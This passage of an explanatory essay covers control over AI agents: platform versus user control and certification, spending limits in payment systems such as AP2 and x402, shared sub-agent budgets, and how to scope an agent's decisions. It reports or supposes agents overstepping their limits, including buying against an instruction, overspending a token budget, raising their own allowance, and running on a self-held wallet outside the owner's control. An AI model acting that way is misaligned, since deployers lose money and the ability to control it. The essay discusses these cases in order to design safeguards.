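Suppose the provider can improve the AI agent enough to raise every total it contributes to by a tenth. The three-party total rises by 12, and the provider gets a third of that. The total it could produce with the platform alone rises by 3, and it gets a sixth of that. Under platform control, the provider therefore gains 4 + 0.5 = 4.5.

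Under user control, what the provider could produce with the user also rises, by 2.4. The provider receives a sixth of this increase, which brings its gain to 4.9. If the improvement costs 4.7, the provider makes it only if the user has control. The user likewise has less reason to set up the AI agent carefully if the platform can block it afterwards. Even under user control, though, the provider receives much less than the 12 its improvement is worth, so it still invests too little.

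#### Why user control leaves too little spent on safety

Suppose a safety measure would reduce expected harm by 6. This raises the three-party total by 6 but doesn't change any pair's total, so the provider gets a third of the benefit and won't spend more than 2 on the measure. Zhang and Xu conclude that user control needs to be combined with something that makes the provider take more care.

The proposed solution would give the user control only if the AI agent is certified. An agent whose expected harm is below a published limit would get protected access, and the platform couldn't refuse it merely for being automated. Otherwise, the platform would keep its veto. In the invented example, certification would raise the provider's share from 25 to 29, so the provider will seek it only if meeting the standard costs no more than 4. If the limit is too strict, nobody applies and the platform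 keeps control.

The standard would cover requirements such as the user's explicit permission, reliable records, limits on how often the AI agent contacts the site, and the ability to revoke access immediately. A platform could still suspend a certified AI agent, but it would have to record a technical reason, and the provider could appeal.

Someone also has to do the certifying. A platform knows its own systems best, but it could use the standard to keep out competitors. A government body would have more authority but would probably be slow to keep up with new AI agents. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public supervision, at least where the platform competes with the providers it would assess.

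### The simulations

Zhang and Xu illustrate the model with parameter values that they chose themselves, so the results below are not estimates for any real platform.

| | Provider's investment | Total net benefit | Loss compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Control by the user if certified | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

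Moving control from the platform to the user makes little difference. Certification has a much larger effect, but only if the limit on harm is between 0.022 and 0.047, a narrow part of the range Zhang and Xu tried. The best limit is 0.0305, which is so strict that they think the provider might need a subsidy or another incentive to meet it. According to the model's equations, the provider would earn about 1.2 by meeting the standard and about 1.4 by staying uncertified.

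They also varied the assumptions in fourteen ways. The provider invested less under platform control in every case, and certification was best in thirteen. The size of the gains is less reliable. For example, the paper's main results table lists the harm under certification as 0.020, but the formula gives 0.0305.

### How far to trust the model

Zhang and Xu's model uses a single variable, i_A, for both the provider's skill and its care. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two, but this matters more than they suggest, because an AI agent that shops better is automatically safer in the model. User control encourages the provider to invest, so the harm that is supposed to justify certification is slightly lower under user control (about 0.047) than under platform control (about 0.050).

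It also explains most of the benefit of certification. Compared with user control, certification raises the total net benefit by 0.87 but reduces harm by only 0.017. Nearly all the rest comes from forcing the provider to make its AI agent more capable. Real safety measures, such as keeping records or contacting the site less often, may not make an agent better at shopping, in which case most of the gain disappears. The 9.86 also leaves out the cost of running the certification scheme.

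A platform's veto doesn't make anyone safer in the model either. All three parties always reach an agreement, so the platform never keeps a dangerous AI agent out. The provider receives a third of the benefit of reducing harm whether the platform or the user has control, so it spends too little on safety in both cases, although Zhang and Xu present this as the drawback of user control.

This happens because they count harm only when all three cooperate. An AI agent that works on a site against the platform's wishes does no harm in the model, although that is when one would expect the most harm. Suppose instead that it would cause the same harm, and that the platform would bear it. Under user control, the provider's share of the benefit from reducing harm would then fall from a third to a sixth, so in the example it would spend at most 1, not 2, to prevent harm of 6. The share falls because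 an agent that could damage the platform strengthens its provider's bargaining position, and making the agent safer weakens that position. With this change, the model would support Zhang and Xu's concern about user control much better.

If the user and the provider had to pay for the harm themselves, the provider's share would rise to half. Who is liable may therefore matter as much as who has control.

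The model also leaves out Amazon's best argument, which is that people want to use Comet on Amazon partly because of the reviews and product range Amazon has built up. In the model, what the user and the provider can do without the platform's cooperation doesn't depend on how much the platform has invested, so user control never directly weakens the platform's reason to invest.

Suppose improving the store raises the three-party total by 12, the user and platform's total by 6, and the provider and platform's total by 3. The platform gains 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, regardless of who has control. If the improvement also adds 2.4 to what the user and the provider could do without the platform's cooperation, the platform loses a third of that, or 0.8, under user control and gains only 4.7. A realistic model would have to weigh this loss against the extra investment by users and providers.

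The argument that a veto discourages people from building on a platform holds despite all these objections, because it depends only on the basic logic of hold-up. The case for certification is plausible, but the simulations add little support for it.

### Other people's messages

Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with messaging. They model shopping on the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, and messaging on the dispute between WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, and Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. They take only the general type of conflict from each dispute and make no findings about the facts.

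In Zhang and Xu's messaging example, the platform contributes more to the total than in their shopping example, the AI agent contributes less, the initial risk is higher, and the user and the provider find it harder to manage without the platform. User control is still slightly better than platform control, by $0.07 billion a year, compared with $0.52 billion for shopping. Certification adds $1.05 billion in messaging and $2.80 billion in shopping. These amounts depend on the annual values of $30 billion and $50 billion that Zhang and Xu assigned to the two cases, so only the contrast between them is informative.

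Platform control does come out ahead in 46% of the combinations in another of their exercises. There they assume that the initial risk is higher and that only 15% of the provider's investment goes into security if the user has control. This is a rough way of separating skill from care, and it shows that the answer depends heavily on separating them.

An AI agent in a messaging account can read what other people have written to the account holder, see who belongs to which group, and send replies that recipients think the account holder wrote. Those people haven't agreed to this. Zhang and Xu mention them as a reason for stricter standards, but their formula treats harm to outsiders as a cost to the three parties, and the account holder's friends take no part in the bargaining. If nobody has to compensate them, the provider gains nothing by protecting them, whereas in the model it receives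 a third of the benefit. The platform's veto protects them only if the platform has its own reasons to do so. The case for an outside standard, or for making the provider liable, is therefore much stronger than the simulation suggests, because the simulation values lower risk at only $0.05 billion a year, the same as in shopping.

A shop's account contains some of the same kind of information. The retailer can reasonably let an AI agent see stock levels and sales figures, because a mistake with those will mostly hurt the retailer. Access to customers' addresses and messages should require a separate permission, which the retailer should withhold unless the task needs it.

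## Who controls an agent's budget and computing power

An AI agent that orders stock or buys advertising needs access to money as well as accounts. A spending limit gives it a specific right, such as the right to spend up to $500 a week. Whoever can change that limit has residual control over the money, because that person decides on every purchase the limit doesn't allow. Within the limit, the agent has real authority, since nobody reviews purchases before they go through.

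### Approvals and allowances

The retailer keeps the most control by approving every purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, works this way. Wagman predicts in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that this rule won't last, because an agent that always needs approval is just "a faster checkout button".

An allowance leaves more decisions to the AI agent. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper, 2026) describes a system in which the owner of a Cloudflare account has an Account Wallet and can create a Virtual Wallet for each AI agent. The owner can set an allowance, list approved merchants and cap the size of each payment. When spending reaches a limit, someone with authority over the Account Wallet can raise the limit or make a one-time top-up. These limits are optional (Fortune, 2026). When Cloudflare announced the wallets in August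 2026, customers could only reserve a name, and payments were to follow.

The limits also depend on how the AI agent logs in. If it has the account owner's password, it may be able to raise its own allowance.

### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an AI agent may buy and how it may pay. If the retailer is present, they approve the finished order. If not, they approve a set of conditions beforehand. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the second case roughly as follows:

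1. The retailer gives the AI agent a task. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
2. A trusted screen shows both mandates to the retailer, who confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen's software then signs them. This software may not use a language model.
3. The AI agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs the details.
4. The AI agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact order.
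5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the retailer's card, checks the payment against the open payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the order against the open purchase mandate and starts the payment. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and the AI agent receives signed receipts.

A purchase mandate can list acceptable products and quantities. If the retailer approved 100 units and the AI agent tries to order 300, the order fails the merchant's check. The merchant or the credential provider can then ask the retailer to decide.

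Raising a limit requires a new signed mandate. The retailer normally signs it with its key, but AP2 also allows the provider to sign with the provider's key. When the provider signs, merchants and banks have to trust that the retailer approved the conditions, and a dishonest or hacked provider could sign a mandate with a higher limit.

It is less clear how to cancel a mandate. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that the shopping agent offer a way to manage active mandates, but the specification does not cover managing them from anywhere else. A retailer who has stopped trusting the AI agent may therefore have to cancel the mandate through the agent's own app. Having mandates expire quickly reduces this problem. The sample mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lasts one hour.

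### Paying for each request

The payment standard x402 handles small payments for things like data, web content and AI services. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, created it, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. Cloudflare's *x402* describes the steps:

1. The AI agent's software requests something from a server.
2. The server replies that payment is required and gives the price, the currency and the address to pay.
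3. The software signs a payment and repeats the request.
4. The server checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, or uses a service called a facilitator to do both.
5. The server sends what the software asked for.

Under the x402 specification, the facilitator checks the signature, the balance, the amount, the time window and whether the payment matches the server's terms. The facilitator doesn't check whether the wallet's owner wanted the purchase, and the specification leaves budgets to the buyer's software. In one variant, the buyer authorises a maximum and the final charge depends on how much they use. None of these five steps lets the buyer reverse a payment.

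Whoever controls the wallet software sets the AI agent's spending limit. If the agent holds the wallet's key and nothing else restricts it, it can spend the entire balance.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who can raise it | How the retailer can stop the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every purchase | The retailer | The retailer | Refuse the purchase |
| Cloudflare wallet | The owner of the Account Wallet | Anyone with authority over the Account Wallet | Change the limits |
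| AP2 mandate | The retailer, by approving it | The retailer, or in practice the provider if its key signs | Cancel it in the AI agent's app, if possible, or let it expire |
| x402 with no other controls | Whoever controls the wallet software | The same person | Empty the wallet, if the retailer also has the key |

Approving every payment is impractical when payments are very small. OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), a set of conference slides, reports 75.41 million x402 transactions in 30 days, worth $24.24 million, or about 32 cents each on average.

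### Why a limit on each payment doesn't limit spending

Suppose the retailer lets the AI agent make payments of up to $200 without approval. Fifty such payments a day would total $10,000, or $300,000 over 30 days. The agent could also pay for a triple order worth $3,600 in 18 instalments of $200, if the wholesaler agrees.

In AP2, an "amount range" limits one payment, and a separate condition called a "budget" limits the total. The sample mandate has a $200 maximum and no budget, which is safe enough because it doesn't allow the AI agent to use the mandate repeatedly. If the retailer allows repeated use without adding a budget, the $300,000 problem returns. With a budget of $1,000, the AI agent would have to stop after five $200 payments. The units are also easy to get wrong, because AP2 defines the limit on one payment in cents, while its example of a budget appears to be in dollars.

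AP2's rules also require the credential provider to keep a running total of payments and reject any that would take the total over the budget. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* argues that checking a mandate's conditions strictly limits the worst possible outcome. This is true only if the mandate contains the right conditions and someone enforces them.

At the payments company Dakota, each payee can have a separate budget, so adding a payee increases the total an AI agent can spend even if nobody changes an amount. If five payees have budgets of $1,000 each, the agent can spend $5,000, and a sixth payee with the same budget would raise that to $6,000. Dakota therefore requires an overall limit, on either the amount or the number of payments, before anyone can add a payee.

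#### What Cloudflare's limits leave out

In August 2026, InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* found that none of Cloudflare's three controls relates one payment to another. The allowance keeps a running total, so it can prevent the $300,000 outcome. But an owner can't use the controls to make the AI agent check a seller against an approved catalogue before paying, or to stop it from paying two sellers for the same thing within an hour. InfoQ adds that other companies' wallets have similar gaps, so the retailer's own software has to enforce such rules.

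InfoQ also gives the example of requiring approval for a first purchase from a new merchant. The list of approved merchants has a similar effect, since the owner has to add a merchant before the AI agent can pay it.

Simultaneous payments are another possible weakness. Suppose the allowance has $500 left and the AI agent makes four payments of $200 at once. If the wallet checks each payment before subtracting the others, all four pass, and the agent spends $800. Cloudflare had not published how its allowance handles this. AP2 tells the shopping agent not to reuse a mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt, and it allows but doesn't require credential providers and payment processors to refuse overlapping payments.

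### Who pays for a purchase that nobody wanted

The person who controls an AI agent's spending limit may not bear the loss when the agent spends badly within it. Wagman imagines someone giving an AI agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. All the payments are authorised, and the merchants deliver what the agent ordered. Wagman distinguishes authorisation to spend from authorisation to judge, and payment systems can verify only the first.

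PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's analysis that software has no legal personhood in the United States, so a user, developer, platform or other legal party must bear the liability for an AI agent's mistakes.

The charge first reaches the deployer's card or account, so the deployer bears the loss unless someone else has to refund it. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave delivery and returns to the merchant, so the retailer might be able to send unwanted stock back. The terms also preserve the usual rights to dispute a card payment. Wagman accepts that returns and payment disputes may sometimes help, but argues that no rule yet clearly settles whether the user, the provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company should bear the loss when the AI agent's judgement was at fault.

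AP2 doesn't settle this either. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its records are meant to help payment networks decide who is accountable. A card network could compare the signed mandate with the details of the dispute. If the retailer's AI agent ordered 300 units and the mandate allowed 100, the records would help the retailer. If the mandate allowed 300, they would show that the merchant and the bank followed instructions, even if no sensible retailer would have placed the order.

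#### Proving what the retailer asked for

An AI agent sometimes ignores a clear instruction. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier, and only the provider's record shows that today's task excluded buying.

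The article suggests turning each task into limits that other companies can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user would approve these limits before the AI agent starts, and every company involved would keep records that refer to them.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would cover part of this. It would generally require AI agents acting for users under documented, limited and revocable authority to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the American standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. But it would not expressly require different companies' records to connect.

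#### Who should bear the loss

Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears a loss, for example by placing it on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Similarly, when card companies introduced chips, they made the party that hadn't adopted them pay for certain kinds of fraud, which gave merchants and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

The retailer can often prevent losses most easily by giving a clearer instruction, such as "ask me before buying anything nonrefundable". If the AI agent misreads a clear instruction, the provider can correct the fault for every customer at once, and a $100,000 correction spread over 10,000 customers costs $10 each. It therefore seems sensible for the retailer, as deployer, to bear losses from vague instructions and for the provider to bear losses when the agent misreads clear ones. If one of them always paid, the other would have less reason to be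 careful. Telling the two kinds of loss apart would require the connected records that the shirt example lacks.

Wagman also wants AI agents to have a duty of loyalty to the user. OpenAI took no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but a provider that earned commissions from merchants could benefit from purchases its customers regret. Making providers pay when their agents misread instructions would partly offset that incentive.

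### Starting machines and using idle ones

Computing power raises the same questions, but a spending limit doesn't fully control it. A draft submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, distinguishes between a credential that lets software make a request, a quota set by the server, and a budget granted by the person the software works for.

Suppose the retailer gives the AI agent a login for a cloud account, expecting it to rent five machines to test advertisements. The cloud host lets the account run up to 100. If the retailer never sets a budget, the host's quota is the only limit. At $2 an hour per machine, running 100 machines for eight hours overnight costs $1,600, instead of $80 for five. A spending alert would not help much if the retailer is asleep, because it doesn't stop the spending. The retailer should also check whether the login lets the agent request a higher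 quota.

A budget in dollars doesn't limit an AI agent's use of machines the retailer has already paid for. If a server with a fixed monthly fee is idle at night, the agent can run thousands of tests on it at no extra cost. The retailer still has the right to decide how to use the server, just as the owner of a printing press decides whether to do a second print run. The retailer might want the server free for the morning's orders, or might not want unattended work running at all. Idle capacity therefore needs its own limit, in machine-hours or in permitted uses.

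AI agents can also create other AI agents. Suppose each agent has a $100 budget and can give each of three new agents the same amount. After three rounds there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, which can spend $4,000 in total, although none has more than $100. The AP2 specification does not cover how one shopping agent would hand a mandate to another.

### Budgets that sub-agents must share

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a rule for this. It begins with an engineering team that set four AI agents to work on research in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 bill arrived. The bill averaged almost $4,300 a day, so a total limit of $1,000 would have stopped the agents within the first day if they spent at a steady rate.

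An Agent Contract specifies seven things: the inputs an AI agent receives, the output it must produce, the tools and skills it may use, its resource limits, its time limit, the test for success and the conditions that end the work. An AI agent can give part of its budget to sub-agents, but their budgets together may not exceed its own. If B is the parent's budget and b₁, b₂ and so on are the sub-agents' budgets, then:

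b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

The parent agent usually keeps 10% to 15% of its budget in reserve. Suppose it has 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and providers charge for. It keeps 10,000 and gives three sub-agents 30,000 each. If the first sub-agent finishes after using 20,000, the remaining 10,000 return to the parent, which then has 20,000 available for the other two. Sub-agents can create more agents, but only within their own shares. In the earlier example, the 40 agents would have $100 between them instead of $4,000.

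Language models often exceed a budget when the only limit is an instruction in the prompt, so a separate program tracks usage and stops an AI agent that exceeds its limit, whether or not the agent cooperates. The program gets the token count only after the model has finished responding, so it can prevent the next call but can't stop an expensive one partway through.

#### What the four experiments found

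In the first experiment, one AI agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limits reduced average usage by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems (52.9%) with the limits and 42 (60%) without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality.

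The experiment doesn't show which limit saved the tokens. Average usage was far below 50,000, so the token limit can rarely have been reached. The saving probably came from the limit on rounds and from prompts that stated how much the agents had left. Usage in the unlimited runs also varied so much that a few runs with very high usage must account for much of their average.

The second experiment gave 50 research topics to a chain of three AI agents. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule on shared budgets, which is unsurprising because the software checks the rule when it hands out the budgets and can refuse to give out too much. Actual usage is harder to control. One agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the software stopped it. Report quality varied much less with limits than without, but mainly because one unlimited run failed badly.

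In the third, an AI agent solved 50 logic puzzles under three settings. With no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, it got 70% right and ran out of time on 26%. With moderate reasoning and 90 seconds, it got 86% right and ran out of time on 10%. If timeouts counted as failures, they explain the whole 16-point difference in accuracy.

The fourth covered 24 urgent tasks in crisis communication. Quality requirements and a limit on repeated attempts cut token usage by 23% with no clear change in quality. One AI agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

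The experiments are good evidence that simple limits stop loops, which is what the team with the $47,000 bill needed. But they used small models from 2025, and none tested an AI agent that was trying to get round its limits. A token budget also would not have helped the retailer judge the triple order, since an AI agent can make a bad purchase with very few tokens.

### AI agents that pay for their own computing

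AI agents are getting the means to buy computing power. Papper expects Cloudflare's wallets to pay for AI inference, the computing a model needs to produce its answers. PixelMind AI describes another Cloudflare arrangement that lets an AI agent set up a cloud account and pay for services, with a default limit of $100 a month for each company it buys from. An agent buying from ten companies could therefore spend $1,000 a month, so the retailer needs an overall limit here as well.

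In both cases the AI agent spends someone else's money, and that person can stop paying. An AI agent that earned income and used it to rent its own machines would be harder to stop. Even if the retailer closed its account, the agent could keep working as long as it held the wallet's key and a host accepted its money.

A Cloudflare Virtual Wallet should prevent this, because the account owner caps what the AI agent can spend. A wallet whose key only the agent holds has no such cap. The retailer can avoid the problem by sending the shop's income to an account the agent can't spend from and paying the agent's computing costs from a separate, limited budget.

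## Setting an agent's scope

A budget limits how much an AI agent can spend, but leaves open what it may do with the money, or with the accounts and machines it can already use. The deployer has to settle that separately by setting the agent's scope. One way to do it follows the theory's division between the uses a contract names and the uses it leaves open:

1. List the assets the AI agent could use, including accounts, credentials, money, computing power and data.
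2. Write down the decisions that you can specify, such as a spending limit or a ban on sharing the customer list.
3. Sort the remaining decisions by how much a mistake could cost and whether anyone could undo it.
4. Assign each kind of decision to the AI agent, to the deployer, or to "stop and report".
5. Remove any access that the task doesn't need.

Listing the assets takes longer than it sounds, because access to one asset often gives access to others. An AI agent that can read the shop's email can usually reset the passwords of the shop's other accounts, so the email account belongs on the list even if the task involves no email.

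The table shows how the sorting might come out for the retailer.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | The AI agent decides (rewording an advertisement) | The AI agent decides, up to a weekly total (refunds of $20) |
| Large loss | The AI agent decides if someone would notice in time, and otherwise the retailer does (halving every price) | The retailer decides (the triple order, the customer list) |

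When a decision belongs to the retailer, the AI agent asks and does other work while it waits. "Stop and report" applies when continuing would itself be dangerous, such as when the agent discovers that its login also opens another shop's account, or that it can finish the task only by bypassing a limit.

Nobody can list every decision in advance, so the retailer also needs a default for unlisted ones. Whoever decides by default has residual control in practice. If that is the AI agent, it has real authority over everything the retailer failed to think of. Making the agent stop instead avoids this, but the work may halt several times a day. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent go ahead with an unlisted decision when the possible loss is below a stated amount and easy to undo, and to make it ask otherwise.

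The retailer should also say what the AI agent should do if nobody answers. If the wholesaler's offer expires at midnight and the retailer is asleep, the agent can let it lapse and place the usual order. The shop then misses a discount, but it doesn't risk $3,600 on stock that may not sell.

Removing access comes last because the earlier steps show what access the task requires. For example, if the retailer has kept every decision about suppliers, the AI agent doesn't need the supplier login. It can send the retailer a proposed order instead.

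### Writing more terms or granting fewer assets

The retailer can reduce the number of unspecified decisions by writing more terms or by giving the AI agent fewer assets to decide about.

Standards for American prisons show how much written terms can settle. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes the 463 standards that the American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had published for adult institutions. The food standards are fairly precise, covering the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals. But most of the others require only that a prison have a written policy, without saying what should be in it. The standard on force allows guards to use it as a last resort in justifiable self-defence, to protect people or property, and to prevent escapes, but guards still have to decide what is justifiable.

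A term covers only what its author foresaw, but removing an asset can also prevent decisions that nobody foresaw. Without the supplier login, the AI agent can't accept the triple order. It also can't switch wholesalers or agree to pay in advance, even if the retailer never thought of those possibilities.

Removing an asset also removes its combinations with other assets. An AI agent needs both the customer list and the shop's email account to write to every customer. Going from four assets to three cuts the number of pairs the retailer has to think about from six to three.

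Withholding an asset prevents good uses as well as bad ones. Often the retailer can grant part of an asset instead, such as a view of the sales figures that the AI agent can't edit, a customer list without names and addresses, or a login that expires on Friday. Terms are the better choice for uses that the retailer can foresee and check in the records. Withholding the asset is safer when its possible misuses are too varied to list and the agent can do the task without it.

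### Three campaigns or a better quarter

How much a scope has to cover depends largely on the task. The retailer could give the AI agent a bounded deliverable, such as three advertising campaigns by 1 March for $6,000 in all, or an open-ended mandate, such as raising the shop's sales over the next quarter.

| | Three campaigns for $6,000 | Raise sales for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Money | How to divide the $6,000 | How much to spend, and on what |
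| Methods | What the advertisements show and claim | Whether to advertise, cut prices, change the products or do something else |
| Stock | Nothing | What to order, how much, and from whom |
| Customers | Which groups should see the advertisements | Also whom to contact, how often, and how generously to treat returns |
| Computing power | How many versions to test | Also whether to rent more machines or start other AI agents |
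| Finish | Nothing, since the work ends with the third campaign | Whether to stop early if sales are already good, or if the methods are doing harm |

To run the campaigns, the AI agent needs an advertising account, some product photographs and the $6,000. It doesn't need to change prices, order stock or see customers' names. It could still do damage, for instance by making a false claim about a product, but the retailer can read all three campaigns before they run. The sales mandate, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to use nearly everything the shop has.

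A target, a budget and a deadline aren't enough to bound a mandate. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, suggested testing an AI by telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. Hadfield and Koh discuss this instruction, as does Kolt, who finds that it leaves open whether any platform will do, what unstated limits apply, when the AI agent should seek the user's consent, and whether it may pass work on to other people or AI systems. An order for three campaigns describes the thing to be made, whereas this instruction describes a result and leaves out the method.

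The retailer can divide an open-ended mandate into bounded tasks, such as campaigns in January, new prices for 20 products in February and a proposed stock order in March. The retailer then makes the decisions that arise between these tasks. But this requires knowing which tasks will raise sales, and the retailer may have wanted the AI agent because they don't know. In that case it may be better to keep the open-ended mandate and require the agent to stop under certain conditions, such as when it has spent $6,000 or customers have returned more than 8% of orders.

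### When the AI agent should ask

To sort decisions by the size of the loss, the retailer needs to know how large a loss justifies a question. Suppose a question takes up $15 of someone's time and the AI agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong. If a wrong decision would cost L, letting the agent decide costs 0.02 × L on average. It should ask when this is more than the cost of the question:

0.02 × L > 15, or L > 15 / 0.02 = $750

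Suppose the AI agent makes 400 decisions a week, and a mistake costs $200 on average. If it never asks, it makes about eight mistakes, which cost 400 × 0.02 × $200 = $1,600. If it always asks, the questions cost 400 × $15 = $6,000. So approving every decision would cost the retailer $4,400 a week more than letting the agent decide alone.

The average can hide a few decisions where a mistake would cost far more, though. Suppose a mistake would cost $100 in 380 of the 400 decisions and $2,100 in the other 20, which still averages $200. The AI agent should then ask only about those 20.

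| Policy | Cost of questions | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Always ask | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Ask when the possible loss exceeds $750 | $300 | $760 | $1,060 |

These figures assume that the person who answers is always right. If that person is wrong 0.5% of the time, asking reduces the risk by only 1.5 percentage points, and the threshold rises to 15 / 0.015 = $1,000. If the person approves everything without reading it, asking doesn't reduce the risk at all, so no potential loss is large enough to justify it.

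The threshold should also be lower for unusual decisions, because an AI agent is likely to make mistakes more often there. An overall error rate of 2% could mean four mistakes in 20 unusual decisions and four in 380 routine ones. The agent should then ask about an unusual decision when the possible loss is above $75, and about a routine one only when it is above $1,425. The triple order is unusual and could cost far more than $75, so the agent should ask.

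#### Where the rule fails

The rule relies on averages, so it is a poor guide to a loss the shop could not survive. Suppose every decision has a one-in-100,000 chance of destroying a shop worth $1 million. The expected loss is $10 per decision, so under the rule the AI agent shouldn't ask a question that costs $15. But at 400 decisions a week, the chance of losing the shop within a year is about 19%. Asking about every decision would cost $312,000 a year, so the retailer should instead make the disaster impossible, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't delete. The retailer would also be unwise to rely on the estimate, since even a thousand decisions without a disaster provide almost no evidence that the risk is as low as one in 100,000.

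Mistakes may also be linked. The AI agent might wrongly believe that the wholesaler's prices include tax, and so misjudge all 400 decisions. If there is a 2% chance of this, the expected loss is still $1,600, but it now comes from a small chance of losing $80,000 in one week. No single decision is worth a question under the $750 rule, but one $15 question about the tax would prevent the whole loss. So the AI agent should check any assumption that many of its decisions share, and weigh the total possible loss across all of them.

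The rule also fails if the retailer counts only the shop's own losses. Suppose passing a customer's messages to an advertising service would cost the shop $50 in lost business and the customer $5,000. If the AI agent has a 2% chance of making this mistake, the shop's expected loss is $1, but the combined expected loss is $101. The agent should ask before sharing the messages or, better still, have no access to them.

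### What prison contractors cut

Some losses never appear in the figures. Hart and colleagues used the property-rights theory to examine what happens when a decision-maker gains from a result that is easy to measure and also controls things that nobody has written down. Their main case was a government choosing between running a prison itself and paying a private company to do it. Hart and colleagues count the right to run a prison for some years as residual control for that period, so the company may have control without owning the building.

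In their model, a prison's manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the other effort raises quality by β(i) after its own costs. The contract is vague enough to allow both kinds of change. If someone could write a contract covering everything, the manager would choose e and i to maximise the gain to everyone:

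c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keeps the saving. To be paid for better quality, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises:

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

The damage to quality, b(e), has dropped out, so the contractor cuts costs too far. A manager the government employs needs permission for either change, and so has to bargain over the net benefit of both:

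(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Here λ measures how hard the manager is to replace, from 0 to 1. The manager again takes the damage into account, but gets at most half of any gain and so does too little of everything.

In an invented example with amounts in thousands of dollars, effort e saves 20√e, and each dollar saved does 60 cents of damage to quality. The government's manager is irreplaceable, so λ is 1. The net gain is the saving minus the damage and e.

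| | Effort spent cutting costs | Saving | Damage to quality | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 16 | 80 | 48 | 16 |
| Private contractor | 100 | 200 | 120 | −20 |
| Government manager | 4 | 40 | 24 | 12 |

The contractor's prison costs the least, so anyone who looked only at costs would consider it a success. But if each dollar saved did only 10 cents of damage, the contractor's cuts would produce a net gain of 80, compared with about 61 for the government manager's. That case resembles garbage collection, where Hart and colleagues favour private companies because cutting corners does little harm. They also favour private weapons makers, because a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and then test it.

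Contractors have at least as much reason as a government manager to improve quality, because they are harder to replace. Hart and colleagues show that this can outweigh the effect of cost cuts, so contractors don't always provide lower quality.

The evidence on prisons is thin. Private prisons in America were perhaps 10% cheaper in the 1990s, mainly because they paid guards less. A Tennessee government report compared a private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison recorded 214 injuries to staff and prisoners, against 21 and 51 in the public ones, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state still rated all three highly, and thought the prisons might have recorded incidents differently. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico found the private one better.

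A clearer example is a detention centre in New Jersey that ESMOR, a private company, ran for the immigration service. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract specified what kind of workers to hire, but its terms allowed guards whose experience was in guarding warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract by giving them too little training, so gaps in the contract explain only part of what went wrong.

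An AI agent with a sales target and a wide scope is in much the same position as the contractor. It could make returns harder, email customers every day or switch to a cheaper supplier whose goods wear out sooner. Each of these might raise this quarter's sales without breaking any rule the retailer had written. The agent doesn't keep the money, but if it pursues only the sales figure, it ignores the damage just as the contractor does. Models that take account of what the user would probably want should do this less.

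A contractor who served customers directly would lose them by cutting quality, and Hart and colleagues find that enough competition can make private supply the best arrangement. A shop's customers can also leave if its AI agent cuts quality. But a quarter's sales reflect only the customers who leave before the quarter ends, so judging the agent over a year would capture more of the damage from those cuts.

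Keeping control has fewer drawbacks with an AI agent than with a prison manager, because having to ask doesn't reduce the agent's effort. The retailer loses only time, both in answering and in waiting for work to resume. So the retailer should keep decisions that could harm an aspect of quality nobody has written down, such as how to handle returns, and can give the agent more freedom where quality is easy to specify and test.

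### The case for a wider scope

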